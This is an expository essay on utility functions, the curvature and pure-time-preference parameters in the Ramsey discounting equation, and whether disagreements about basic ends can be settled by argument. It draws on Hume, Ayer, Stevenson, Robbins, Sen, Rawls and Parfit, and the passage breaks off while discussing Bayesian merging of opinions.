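# Whether utility functions can be argued over, and how uncertainty about values affects the weighing of different times

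## What a utility function is and how value at different times is weighted

A utility function gives each outcome a number, so that one can rank outcomes and compare gambles by their average number. Economists use such functions to judge policies whose costs and benefits fall on different people in different years, such as how much a country should save, whether to build a flood barrier, or how fast to cut carbon emissions. These judgements need two weights that a forecast of the policy's effects does not supply. The first is how quickly extra consumption loses value as people grow richer, and the second is how much a benefit counts when it comes a century from now instead of today. Two people who agree on every forecast can still recommend different policies because they choose different weights. Moral philosophers and welfare economists (economists who judge how good or bad states of affairs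 are) have long asked whether argument can settle such a disagreement. They have also asked what someone who does not know which weights are right should do.

### Three uses of the term

Broome (1991), in *Utility*, recalls that Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, meant by "utility" an object's tendency to produce benefit or happiness. Economists now often use the word only to describe choices. For Friedman, in *Utility*, saying that an apple has more utility for someone than an orange means only that, given the choice, he will take the apple. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern extended this kind of description to gambles. They proved that if a person's preferences meet certain conditions of consistency, one can assign numbers to the outcomes such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher average number. As with temperature scales, one may change the zero point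 and the size of the unit, but nothing else. So if the difference between A and B is twice the difference between C and D on one such scale, it is twice on all of them.

A utility function can also be a planner's standard for judging outcomes. *Discounting for Public Policy* (Greaves 2017) describes a benevolent planner who gives higher numbers to better states of the world, whatever the people in them would choose. Other writers use "utility function" for a person's final ends, meaning the things she wants for their own sake and how much she wants each. The economist John Harsanyi read von Neumann and Morgenstern's numbers this way, as measuring how important people's goals are to them.

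The three uses of "utility" can easily refer to different things, and Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, thinks that sharing one word has done real damage. He cites a point that Kenneth Arrow made in 1951. One could square all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's numbers and say that the person maximises the average of the square root. She would behave exactly the same way, so we cannot tell from her behaviour which of the two scales measures how good things are for her. In Broome's own example, the goodness of a person's day depends only on the hours she spends thinking hard about philosophy. If utility simply measured her good, one certain hour would be exactly as good for her as an even chance of two hours or none. Perhaps it is, but the certain hour may well be better, and we cannot tell which is true from the mathematics.

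The dispute about curvature and time concerns the planner's standard. Watching what people choose can test a description of their choices, but not a claim about how much the welfare of people in 2126 ought to count. Those who defend such a claim are likely to end up appealing to what they value for its own sake, so final ends also enter the dispute, as grounds for the standard.

The example of Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who founded this field, shows why it is useful to keep the uses apart. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to count later enjoyments for less than earlier ones. Yet he had discounted the future himself in an earlier talk to the Apostles, a private Cambridge society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) report the economist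 Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that Ramsey used his personal rate in the talk and the rate for public decisions in the paper. If Akao is right, Ramsey neither changed his mind nor contradicted himself.

### Curvature and bounded utility

"Consumption" in this literature covers whatever a person uses that contributes to her well-being and that one can put a price on, from rice and books to clean air. Most economists give the planner's function of consumption this form:

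u(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or u(c) = log c when γ = 1

Here c is one person's consumption, log is the natural logarithm, and γ is the curvature, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. When consumption goes up by 1%, the value of one further unit goes down by about γ%. If consumption doubles, the next unit is worth half as much when γ = 1 and a quarter as much when γ = 2. When γ = 0, an extra pound does as much good for a millionaire as for a beggar. The formula assumes that γ is the same at every level of consumption. Greaves says economists make this assumption merely to keep the mathematics tractable.

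Small differences in γ have large effects. When γ = 1, doubling consumption always adds log 2, or about 0.69, whether it goes from 1 to 2 or from 10 to 20. When γ = 2, utility is −1/c, so going from 1 to 2 raises it from −1 to −0.5, a gain of 0.5, while going from 10 to 20 raises it from −0.1 to −0.05, a gain of only 0.05. The second doubling is therefore as good as the first when γ = 1, but only a tenth as good when γ = 2. Gains can be compared only within the same function. The 0.69 and the 0.5 can't be compared, because each function has its own unit. The minus signs have no significance, because the zero point is arbitrary.

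When γ = 2, utility is bounded, meaning it never passes a fixed ceiling however much people consume. Raising consumption from 1 to infinity adds only 1 unit of utility, and the first doubling provides half of that. Utility is bounded for every γ above 1 because the exponent 1−γ is then negative, so c^(1−γ) shrinks towards zero as consumption rises. When γ = 1, utility rises slowly but has no ceiling.

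The formula by itself puts the ceiling on utility at zero, so if death also counts as zero, every life ranks below death. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), which models the economic gains and extinction risk from advanced AI, therefore adds a constant, which becomes the new ceiling. The constant doesn't affect comparisons between levels of consumption, but it determines how much a person would lose by dying.

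Ramsey assumed that economic causes alone could never give people more than a certain finite rate of enjoyment, and he called the highest rate they could reach or approach "Bliss". In his illustrative table, which was not based on data, a family with £500 a year enjoys 5 units of utility, one with £1,000 enjoys 6, one with £2,000 enjoys 7, and one with £5,000 enjoys 8, which is Bliss.

### One number, three jobs

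A planner who uses this formula adds up utility over people and over years, and averages it over possible outcomes. All three operations use the same function u, so γ sets how averse the planner is to inequality between people, to inequality between years, and to risk.

The first is about risk. A gamble with even chances of $50 and $150 has an average payoff of $100. It is as good as a certain $86.60 if γ = 1, and a certain $75 if γ = 2. The higher the curvature, the more one should pay to avoid the gamble.

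γ also fixes how much it matters that one person has more than another. The economist Arthur Okun imagined carrying money from rich to poor in a leaky bucket and asked how much leakage one would tolerate. In Greaves's version one person has £100,000 and another has £20,000. A transfer takes £40,000 from the first, but three quarters of it leaks away, leaving them with £60,000 and £30,000. Someone who finds the two situations equally good is committed to a γ of about 1.2. A planner with γ = 1 would refuse the transfer, and one with γ = 2 would make it, even though £30,000 has vanished.

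The same comparison applies to people living in different centuries. If consumption grows by 2% a year, people a hundred years from now will consume about 7.4 times as much as people today. An extra unit of consumption for them then counts for 1/7.4 as much as an extra unit today when γ = 1, and about 1/55 as much when γ = 2. High curvature therefore makes a planner reluctant to ask people today to make sacrifices for richer people in the future.

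It is far from obvious that one number should represent all these attitudes. A person can coherently be relaxed about risk and strongly opposed to inequality. And if inequality is bad because poor people suffer from being shut out of the life around them, that is a reason to care about inequality between neighbours, but hardly between people who live two centuries apart. Some economists have built models that give each attitude its own parameter. But Harsanyi proved a theorem that ties attitudes to risk and inequality together, given some plausible premises.

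Measurements do not clearly favour either camp. Greaves reports an estimate of γ between 2 and 4, based on the insurance people buy. In a questionnaire about choices on behalf of grandchildren, the median γ was 2 to 3 for questions about risk and about 2 for questions about inequality. British tax rates implied a γ of 1.97 in 1973–4 and between 1.3 and 1.4 in the late 1990s, assuming the government wanted every taxpayer to give up the same amount of utility. These figures are close enough to use a single γ as an approximation. But they describe behaviour, and getting from them to the γ a planner should use takes a further argument.

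### Adding up welfare over time

To judge a whole future, the standard approach takes the utility of each year and adds the years together, with a weight on each:

V = the sum, over all years t, of e^(−ρt) × N(t) × u(c(t))

V is total welfare, N(t) is the number of people alive in year t, and c(t) is what each of them consumes. The formula assumes that everyone alive in a given year consumes the same amount, a simplification that Greaves considers far from harmless. The factor e^(−ρt) applies the pure time preference ρ, which is the yearly rate at which welfare counts for less only because it comes later. If ρ = 0, the factor is always 1 and welfare counts equally in every year.

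Because the rate compounds, small values of ρ do a great deal of work over long periods. Take one unit of welfare, such as a day's relief from migraine for one person:

| ρ, per year | What a unit of welfare 100 years away counts for | Years until a unit counts for half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 693 |
| 1.5% | 0.22 | 46 |
| 3% | 0.05 | 23 |

At a 3% annual discount rate, relieving twenty people's migraines a century from now is worth about as much as relieving one person's today. The future sufferers are no richer and their migraines are no milder, so the difference in weight comes entirely from the date.

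### The Ramsey equation

Public bodies rarely discount welfare directly. They compare sums of money or goods, so they need a social discount rate, r, which is the yearly rate at which they discount future consumption for whatever reason. Ramsey warned against confusing this rate with the rate at which welfare is discounted. A man who can lend at 5% will value £100 now and £105 in a year equally, but we can infer little from this about whether he cares less about next year's happiness. He may expect to be richer by then and to benefit less from each extra pound.

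One can derive r from the sum above in a few steps. An extra unit of consumption today adds u′(c₀) to total welfare, where u′ is the value of one more unit at the present level of consumption, c₀. An extra unit in year t adds e^(−ρt) × u′(c(t)). With the constant-curvature form, u′(c) = c^(−γ), so the later unit is worth this fraction of the earlier one:

e^(−ρt) × (c(t)/c₀)^(−γ)

If consumption per person grows at a steady rate g, then c(t)/c₀ = e^(gt), and the fraction becomes e^(−(ρ+γg)t). Future consumption therefore loses value at the yearly rate

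r = ρ + γg

This is the Ramsey equation. The social discount rate, r, equals pure time preference plus curvature times the growth rate of consumption. A small project that costs consumption now and pays it back later raises total welfare only if its yearly return is above r.

Suppose ρ is 1%, γ is 2 and consumption grows by 2% a year. Then r is 5%, and a benefit of £1,000 in a hundred years justifies spending at most about £7 today. Four of the five percentage points come from growth, so a planner who thinks pure time preference indefensible and sets ρ at zero still discounts at 4%, and would spend up to about £18. Choices of this kind have led leading economists to use very different rates for climate change, such as Nicholas Stern's 1.4% and William Nordhaus's 5%. If consumption instead shrank by 1% a year, the same ρ and γ would give an r of −1%, and a unit of consumption for our poorer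 descendants would be worth more than a unit for us.

People confuse three reasons for discounting the future, only one of which is pure time preference. The growth term, γg, discounts a later pound because its owner will probably be richer, so it would be zero if growth stopped. Another reason is that future people may never exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) shows that a yearly chance of extinction enters the sum exactly as ρ does. A planner with ρ = 0 who sees a 0.1% chance of extinction each year gives welfare a century from now a weight of 0.90, the same as a planner with ρ = 0.1% who is sure of survival. Stern's 0.1% is an allowance for extinction, as Greaves points out, although tables often list it as pure time preference. To find someone's real ρ, one would have to ask how much less a benefit counts for her because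 it comes later, when its recipients are certain to exist and are no better off than we are.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A father with £1,000 to spare can spend it on a family holiday this summer or save it for his daughter's studies in ten years' time. He does not know whether she will want to study, what the fees will be, or what the savings will earn. This is empirical uncertainty, which means not knowing what is or will be the case. Time will remove it, and better forecasts would reduce it now. Even if a perfectly reliable forecaster told him all of this, and how much each of them would enjoy the holiday, he might still wonder how much a benefit to his daughter at eighteen should weigh against a smaller pleasure for the whole family this year. The forecaster could not resolve this normative uncertainty, which means not knowing which values, or which weights on them, are right.

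In the Ramsey equation, Greaves classes the growth rate g as an empirical unknown, and ρ and γ as matters of "evaluative" uncertainty, her word for the normative kind. This classification is clear for ρ, once the risk of extinction is excluded, but less clear for γ. An extra pound matters less to the rich partly because it does less for their lives, and evidence can bear on how much less. But γ may also reflect a conviction that gains to the badly off matter more, even when the gain in well-being is the same size. Two planners who disagree about γ may therefore disagree about psychology, justice, or both, and one cannot tell which from their values of γ alone.

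## Whether basic ends can be argued over

Suppose two planners agree on every question about psychology, including how much an extra pound adds to the well-being of a rich person and of a poor one. They still choose different values of γ, because one cares more about the badly off. Many philosophers and economists have held that these planners have nothing left to argue about. They can bargain or vote, but neither can show that the other is mistaken. If that is right, it applies to ρ as well, since a planner who gives less weight to welfare in 2126 may be making no mistake about what will happen then.

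The writers who made this case had different purposes. David Hume wanted to explain what moves people to act, A. J. Ayer and Charles Stevenson wanted to explain what moral words mean, and Lionel Robbins and Milton Friedman wanted to say what economists can claim to know.

### Hume on reason and the passions

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume attacked the old idea that people are virtuous when reason overrules their passions. By "passions" he meant desires, aversions and emotions of every kind. He divided reasoning into working out how ideas relate to one another, as in mathematics, and learning from experience what causes what. He argued that neither moves anyone to act by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts to learn what sum will pay his debt, but he would not care about the total if he did not want to pay. Likewise,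 we do not care that one thing causes another if we are indifferent to both.

Hume inferred that reason cannot oppose a passion either, because only an opposing impulse could hold a passion back, and reasoning produces no impulses. He also argued that a passion such as anger, unlike a belief, cannot be false, because it does not represent anything, any more than thirst or height does. We call a passion unreasonable when it depends on something that does not exist, or when the person chooses means that will not get him what he wants, but in both cases the mistake is in a belief. For example, someone who longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious stops longing for it when he learns that it isn't.

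Outside these cases, Hume thought, reasoning can neither justify nor condemn a preference. A man does not go against reason if he would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched, or if he accepts his own ruin to spare a stranger a slight discomfort. In the same passage, Hume says the same of preferring what one admits to be one's lesser good. So a man who takes a small pleasure today over one he knows would be larger next year makes no error that Hume would recognise.

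Hume also had an explanation for why this sounds wrong. Some desires are calm, such as the love of life, kindness to children, or a general wish for good. We feel them so faintly that we easily mistake them for conclusions of reason. On this account, a planner who is certain that reason requires giving every century equal weight may just have a calm desire that things go well in every century.

### From passions to value judgements

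Hume's argument was about what moves people to act, whereas a planner who sets γ at 2 makes a claim about which outcomes are better, and may make it without any emotion. The argument extends to her claim only if value judgements, like passions, do not represent facts.

Ayer held this view in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). If I tell a man that he acted wrongly in stealing some money, I state only that he stole it. The word "wrongly" expresses my disapproval, as a tone of horror might. Another person may feel differently about stealing, but he cannot contradict me, because neither of us has said anything true or false.

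The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore had already objected to a related theory, on which moral statements report the speaker's feelings. On that theory, a man who calls thrift a virtue and a man who calls it a vice could both be right, so they would not be disputing. Moore thought it obvious that people do dispute such things. Ayer, in the book's chapter *Critique of Ethics and Theology*, admitted that his own theory had the same consequence, and he denied that people ever really dispute about value. He observed that when we try to win someone over, we tell him that he has mistaken the agent's motive, misjudged the effects, or overlooked some special circumstance. We hope that he will share our attitude once he agrees about the facts, and he usually does, because most people we argue with had the same moral upbringing as we did. If he doesn't, we give up arguing and turn to abuse.

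Ayer allowed one more kind of argument. If someone condemns every action of a certain type, we can show him that a particular action belongs to that type, and then he must condemn it to be consistent. But Ayer held that we cannot argue for the principle itself. He challenged doubters to invent even an imaginary argument about value that does not turn out to be about logic or fact.

Ayer's theory of meaning did not last. It counted a statement as meaningful only if it was true by definition or could be tested by experience, and the theory itself seems to be neither. But one can reject the theory and still accept his observation about how people argue. The American philosopher Stevenson gave a more careful version in *Facts and Values* (1963). People disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot both be true, and they disagree in attitude when their attitudes cannot both be satisfied and at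 least one of them wants the other to change. Two friends who want to dine together but prefer different restaurants disagree in attitude, even if they agree about the food and the prices. This answers Moore better than Ayer did, because the two men can now really disagree about thrift. Some philosophers think the difficulty remains. In *A Normative Theory of Disagreement*, Bex-Priestley and Shemmer point out that if moral judgements are like desires, it is puzzling that we so often take people to disagree about morals.

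In most moral arguments people disagree in both their beliefs and their attitudes. In one of Stevenson's examples, a union representative says workers ought to earn more, and the company's representative says they ought not. Evidence can settle any disagreement they have about the cost of living or the company's earnings, but their attitudes determine which facts they think relevant. If the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will reply that this is beside the point, even if true, because it is unlikely to change anyone's attitude. The two sides will stop arguing if both come to favour the higher wage, even if they still disagree about the cost of living. But if they agree about every fact and still want different wages, neither will think the dispute settled.

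Stevenson declined to say how often that last case occurs. He claimed only that two people could share all their beliefs, make no error of logic and overlook no evidence, and still differ in attitude because of temperament, upbringing or social position. He thought it useful to assume that agreement on the facts will always produce agreement in attitude, since people who assume this keep looking for evidence, but he saw no reason to think it true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, Yale denied him tenure, apparently because he had concluded that reasoning may be unable to resolve some ethical disputes.

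Stevenson's account is weaker on what counts as a reason. He included any statement of fact that a speaker thinks likely to change attitudes. Richard Brandt, a colleague, objected that a man might turn against socialised medicine because his club would expel anyone who approved of it, which is surely irrelevant to whether socialised medicine is good. Stevenson replied that calling a consideration irrelevant is a further moral judgement, about what ought to influence people, and that he was only describing how moral argument goes. The reply is consistent, but it has the awkward consequence that people may also differ in attitude about whether someone has argued well about ends or merely effectively.

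### Robbins and Friedman on disagreements about policy

Economists separately reached a similar view. Scarantino, in *On the Role of Values in Economic Science*, counts Robbins's *Essay* and Friedman's article on method as the two most important twentieth-century works on economic methodology. In these works, Robbins and Friedman both held that science cannot settle conflicts between ends.

Robbins, in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), wrote that if people disagree about ends "it is a case of thy blood or mine", or of live and let live if the difference is small or the opponent strong, but that economists can often help if the disagreement is about means. He imagined a committee of Bentham, Buddha, Lenin and the head of the United States Steel Corporation. They would be unlikely ever to agree on whether charging interest is moral, but they might well agree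 on what happens when a state regulates interest rates, "with Lenin perhaps dissenting".

Robbins also attacked an argument that relies on the idea behind γ. Most English economists of his day held that moving money from the rich to the poor raises total utility, because an extra pound is worth less to someone who has more. Robbins replied that the premise is about how one person ranks her own options, while the conclusion compares two people's satisfactions, which no one can observe. If a man claimed that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from the same income as members of a lower caste, we could mock or condemn his view, but we could not show that it was wrong. Robbins concluded that we assume equal capacity for satisfaction by convention, and that comparing people in this way is a value judgement.

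If Robbins is right, the two planners at the start shared a value judgement, not just a view of psychology, when they agreed on how much a pound does for the rich and for the poor. But he probably overstated how hard it is to compare people's gains. Someone who sees a starving man and a well-fed man each receive a loaf has some evidence, though not proof, about which of them gains more.

On Robbins's view, economists can still help a good deal with choices between ends, because a rational choice requires full awareness of the alternatives one rejects. For example, they can show a government that it cannot have both stable prices and stable exchange rates while conditions change at different speeds in different countries. The government must then give up one of these aims, and economics does not determine which.

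Milton Friedman, in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), was more hopeful. He agreed that there are differences in basic values "about which men can ultimately only fight". But he thought that disinterested people in the West, and especially in the United States, disagree about economic policy mostly because they predict different consequences. His example was the minimum wage. Nearly everyone wants workers to earn a living wage, but supporters of a legal minimum predict that it will reduce poverty, while opponents predict that it will increase poverty by putting people out of work. Friedman presented his view of these disputes as a claim that evidence could overturn.

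Robbins had used the same example to make nearly the opposite point. He took it as established that a minimum wage above the market level causes unemployment, but held that a society could still sensibly want one if it valued ending very low wages more than the jobs it lost. Supporters and opponents could agree completely on Friedman's predictions and still disagree about the law because their utility functions differ in curvature, γ. Suppose ten workers each live on £10,000 a year, and a minimum wage would raise nine of them to £11,500 and leave the tenth unemployed on £4,000. With γ = 1, the nine gain 1.26 units of utility between them and the tenth loses 0.92, so the law is an improvement. With γ = 2, and consumption measured in units of £10,000, the nine gain 1.17 and the tenth loses 1.50, so the law makes things worse.

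### The argument in steps

Put together, these writers supply an argument that none of them stated in full:

1. By argument one can show that a belief is false, that a means will not achieve an end, or that a person's judgements do not fit together. One can show nothing else that counts against an end.
2. Some value judgements are basic, meaning that the people who hold them would keep them whatever the facts turned out to be.
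3. Two people can hold opposing basic judgements, each of which fits with everything else that its holder believes and values.
4. So there can be disagreements about value that no argument can settle.
5. People can tell when they have reached such a disagreement.
6. So at that point it is useless for them to go on arguing.

The conclusion at step 4 is about what is possible, and Stevenson went no further. Robbins went on to step 6 when he wrote that people who disagree about the morality of taking interest, and who understand what they are talking about, have no room for argument. Step 6 depends on step 5, which is a claim about what people can know of themselves and each other.

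The idea of fit in step 1 comes more from Ayer and Robbins than from Hume, who saw nothing unreasonable in knowingly preferring one's lesser good. Including it makes the argument more plausible, because almost everyone agrees that one can object to a person's values by showing that they conflict. It also allows many more objections to a value judgement than Hume's two kinds of mistake do.

### "The utility function is not up for grabs"

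The modern slogan "the utility function is not up for grabs" sounds like a summary of this argument. It circulates on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and decision-making. In a discussion on the forum's wiki, *Talk:The utility function is not up for grabs* (2009), contributors disagreed about what the slogan means. Vladimir Nesov compared a utility function to a prior, the probability one gives a hypothesis before seeing the evidence. He wrote that one can't change either, because both are part of the problem one is trying to solve. DanielLC thought the slogan had things backwards, because one's prior and the evidence leave no choice about what to believe, whereas anyone can have a utility function of her own.

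Nesov reads the slogan as advice not to change your ends to suit a theory. Suppose a woman cares about her grandchildren's future, but a theory of rational choice that she admires has no good way of handling benefits so far off. She should look for a better theory. It would be absurd for her to decide that she doesn't care about her grandchildren because that makes the calculations neater. Someone can follow this advice and still believe that some ends are mistaken, since it only concerns which to change when a person's ends and her theory conflict.

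The slogan can also mean that ends are beyond criticism, so that nobody can be wrong about what to value for its own sake. DanielLC's remark comes close to this claim, which amounts to the Humean conclusion. The advice about theories doesn't support it, and neither does the comparison with priors, since statisticians often criticise each other's priors as unreasonable. A planner who gives her own century extra weight and tells her critics that her utility function is not up for grabs is using good advice about theories to deflect criticism of her ends. She is also deciding for other people, and even if her own ends are simply given, it doesn't follow that they must take them as given.

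Following the advice may even require a person to change the utility function she has written down. The LessWrong essay *Fake Utility Functions* compares hoping to reduce human morality to a simple utility function with hoping to compress a large computer file to ten bits. If the comparison is even roughly right, a formula with one parameter is at best a rough theory of what someone values. When she finds that the formula misdescribes her, she can correct it without changing her ends.

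*De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), by the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker, makes a different claim from the one suggested by its title, which is Latin for "there is no disputing about tastes". Stigler and Becker rejected the usual interpretation of the saying, on which economists stop explaining behaviour once they have traced it to a difference in tastes. They proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and explain differences in behaviour by differences in incomes and prices, including non-monetary costs. In their model, a person who seems to be acquiring a taste for music listens more because practice has taught her to get more out of each hour of listening, while her tastes stay the same.

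This is a proposal about how to explain what people do, and they defended it as useful, not as provable. It does not imply that ends are beyond criticism. If anything, it suggests that people have more similar ends than their behaviour indicates, so the clashes in step 3 are rarer than they look. But people with the same tastes can still disagree, as when two brothers who love their parents' house equally fight over who inherits it.

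### Sen: one cannot know that argument is exhausted

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen attacked step 5 in *The Nature and Classes of Prescriptive Judgements* (1967). He accepted the distinction between basic and non-basic judgements but asked how anyone could tell which kind a given judgement is. His test is to describe different factual circumstances and ask the person whether she would still make the judgement. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) he gave the example of someone who says that a rise in national income makes a country's economic situation better. If she would not say so when the poor had become much poorer, her judgement is not basic.

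The test can show that a judgement is not basic, but never that it is. One circumstance in which she would change her mind proves that it is not basic. But if she keeps her judgement through a hundred questions, she might still change it at the next, because nobody can go through every possible circumstance. Two people who believe that they have come down to "thy blood or mine" may have failed to think of a fact that would have changed one of their minds.

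Sen's test works well on time preference. Suppose a planner says that welfare should count for 1% less with each year of delay. Some of that 1% may allow for the risk of extinction, as Stern's 0.1% does. A questioner could check by asking whether she would use the same rate for people who were certain to exist. He could also ask whether she would keep it if she were confident that forecasts for the distant future were as reliable as forecasts for next year. If not, she was allowing for ignorance. Each time she lowers her rate, she shows that part of it rested on a belief that evidence could correct. Any part she would keep after every such question may be basic, though neither she nor the questioner can be sure.

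Someone who agrees with Hume can accept all this and still hold that step 4 is true. A judgement can be basic even if nobody can prove that it is, just as a man can have no living relatives without being able to prove it. Sen also did not show that the decisive fact exists in any given case, so two people who follow his advice might argue indefinitely without agreeing, and they will sometimes have to vote before the argument is over. Sen's point does defeat Robbins's claim that people who disagree about ends have no room for argument, because Robbins had no way of telling when they had run out of arguments.

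### Rawls: adjusting principles and judgements to each other

Ayer thought an argument about value goes in one direction, from a principle to a case that falls under it. John Rawls, the American political philosopher, described in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) how it can go both ways. People start with what he called considered judgements, which they make calmly, confidently and without standing to gain from the answer. They then look for principles that account for these judgements. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, they may give up either one, and they keep adjusting until the principles and the judgements agree. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium.

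This makes step 3 harder to satisfy than it appears. A person may keep a judgement through every change in the facts and still give it up when she sees that it conflicts with something she values more. Step 3 requires two people whose values are already completely consistent, and perhaps nobody's are. As people adjust their values to resolve such conflicts, they may come closer to agreeing.

Rawls's discussion of saving is an example. A planner who adds up welfare over all generations and sets ρ at zero may have to ask early, poor generations to make very heavy sacrifices for later, richer ones. Some economists avoided this by discounting later welfare. Rawls saw no ethical appeal in time preference itself, and he took the need for it as a sign that the sum of welfare was the wrong principle to start from. He therefore rejected a principle because it conflicted with a judgement about a case,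 which Ayer's account hardly allowed for.

Yet an economist who kept the sum and accepted a positive ρ would also have removed the conflict, so it is unclear what makes Rawls's repair better. A Humean will reply that each of them gave up whatever he cared about less, so an attitude decided the matter both times. Rawls left open whether everyone who followed his method would reach the same principles. If they would not, step 3 is still true of people who have finished reflecting, and step 4 still follows. His method greatly increases what people can usefully say to each other about ends, but it does not guarantee that they will agree.

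### Parfit: indifference to future Tuesdays

The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit argued that some ends are irrational even if the person who holds them is consistent and knows all the facts. Neither Sen nor Rawls made this claim. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit described a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to those that will come on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as much as anyone would. But on any other day he would choose agony next Tuesday over a much milder pain next Wednesday. He has no false beliefs: he knows that the pain will be worse and that he will be the one who feels it, and he does not think that Tuesdays are special. Parfit held that this preference is irrational. If so, step 1 is false, because the man's ends are flawed in a way that does not involve a false belief, a bad choice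 of means or a conflict among his judgements.

The man's preferences do not contradict each other at any single moment, but one could look for a conflict in how they change. On Monday he would pay to have the pain moved from Wednesday to Tuesday, and on Tuesday he would pay to have it moved back, so he could lose money both times. Yet people's preferences change over time in many ways that we do not call irrational, and a man who knows that his will change can plan for it.

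The bolder answer is to deny that a man who is indifferent to his pain on future Tuesdays is irrational. Sharon Street argued in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that the case persuades us largely because we do not imagine it in enough detail. Once we fill in what he would have to be like for all his attitudes to be consistent, he seems extremely strange but no longer obviously mistaken. Hume's calm passions help explain why we first think him irrational. Nearly everyone has a steady aversion to their own future pain, whatever the day of the week, and we could easily mistake such a common, quiet attitude for a requirement of reason.

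The two sides disagree here about what counts as evidence. Parfit relied on the reader's conviction that the man is irrational. Ayer had argued that appealing to intuition is worthless as a test without some way to decide between people whose intuitions conflict. But hardly anyone's intuitions conflict about future Tuesdays, and a conviction that survives reflection in almost everyone is surely some evidence. It falls well short of proof, because people with similar desires would share the conviction whether or not it was true.

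Even if everyone accepted Parfit's verdict, the case would not settle the value of ρ. People who reject pure time preference often say that a date is as arbitrary as a day of the week, so discounting a migraine because it comes in 2126 is like discounting it because it comes on a Tuesday. The planner's defenders can answer that nearly everyone cares about nearness in time in her own life, and does not care in this way about Tuesdays. But wide agreement doesn't prove this attitude right, just as it didn't prove Parfit's verdict. Discounting later generations also differs from discounting one's own later years, because the losses fall on other people.

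### A test case: γ = 1 and a gamble

Imagine a planner who says that every doubling of consumption is equally good, wherever it starts. She adds that this is simply what she values and that no fact would change her mind, so she is claiming γ = 1 as a basic judgement. She also accepts the standard rule of ranking risky policies by their average utility. Everyone in her country consumes £30,000 a year.

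A colleague describes a policy with an even chance of doubling or halving everyone's consumption. With γ = 1, the possible gain and loss are both log 2, so the policy is exactly as good as doing nothing. She finds this acceptable. He then describes a policy with an even chance of multiplying or dividing everyone's consumption by a hundred. The gain and loss are again equal, so she must be indifferent between this gamble and doing nothing. If the better outcome were a pound higher, she would have to take the gamble. But she refuses, because the worse outcome, £300 a year, means starvation for the whole country.

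The table gives the certain level of consumption that is as good as each gamble:

| Even chances of | With γ = 1 | With γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| £15,000 or £60,000 | £30,000 | £24,000 |
| £3,000 or £300,000 | £30,000 | about £5,940 |
| £300 or £3,000,000 | £30,000 | about £600 |

She might move to γ = 2, which would let her turn down all three gambles. But then she must also prefer a certain £601 a year for everyone to an even chance of £300 or £3 million. That means choosing certain destitution over a half chance of escaping it, which she may not like either. The economist Matthew Rabin proved a theorem that shows a similar problem for people who turn down small gambles. She could instead give up the formula with a single γ and decide that curvature is high near starvation and lower above it. Or she could keep γ = 1 for comparing rich people with poor people, but reject the rule that ranks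 gambles by their average utility. Or she could decide that she refused the gamble out of squeamishness, and accept it. Her colleague has shown her that she cannot keep all her judgements, so she has to choose which one to give up.

Suppose she gives up γ = 1. Whether this shows that the judgement was never basic depends on why she changed her mind. If she had not realised that people starve on £300 a year, she revised her judgement because of a fact, so by Sen's test it was not basic. But she may have known about starvation and never worked out what γ = 1 implies for gambles. In that case she learned some mathematics, and her beliefs about the world did not change. Sen's definition concerns changes in factual belief, so her change of mind does not show that the judgement failed his test. It shows that pointing out a conflict with another judgement can lead someone to give up even a judgement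 that no fact would have changed. Step 1 allows for this, but people who call a judgement basic in order to end a discussion usually forget it.

She may also never have valued what γ = 1 describes. She may have cared all along about keeping people out of misery, and picked the logarithm because it seemed to express a reasonable concern for the poor. In that case her ends haven't changed, and she has corrected a bad description of them. Or her colleague may have described the famine so vividly that he changed what she cares about, as Stevenson thought a good orator could. Then γ = 1 may have been basic for her until she gave it up, although she had learned nothing new. An experimenter who records that people changed their minds after hearing an argument still has to find out which of these things happened.

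## How disagreement about facts differs from disagreement about ends

People who accept the Humean argument about ends usually think that evidence can settle disagreements about facts, but not about ends. If two economists disagree about how fast incomes will grow, they can wait for the figures and will sooner or later agree, but no figures will settle a disagreement about how much the welfare of people in 2126 should count.

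Probability theory makes this contrast more precise. A Bayesian represents her beliefs as probabilities and revises them by Bayes' rule. She starts with prior probabilities for everything that might happen, and when she learns something, she drops the possibilities it excludes and scales up the rest in proportion. If two Bayesians with different priors keep seeing the same evidence, their probabilities will become arbitrarily close, but their utility functions will stay exactly as far apart as they were at the start.

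The claim about utility functions is true by construction, because Bayes' rule only changes probabilities. It therefore shows only that this theory has no rule for revising ends, not that people never have good reason to revise theirs. The claim about probabilities needs a proof and holds only under a condition.

### Blackwell and Dubins on merging opinions

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins gave the proof in 1962. They considered two people who watch the same endless sequence of observations, such as coin tosses, but start with different priors about the whole sequence. The proof assumes that neither person rules out anything the other thinks possible. *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996) describes this condition as agreement on "what events are possible". Ruling an event out means giving it a probability of exactly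 zero, so the condition can hold even if one person gives an event 99% and the other gives it one in a billion. When the condition holds, each person gives probability 1 to their opinions merging, which means that the largest difference between their probabilities, across all future events, shrinks towards zero.

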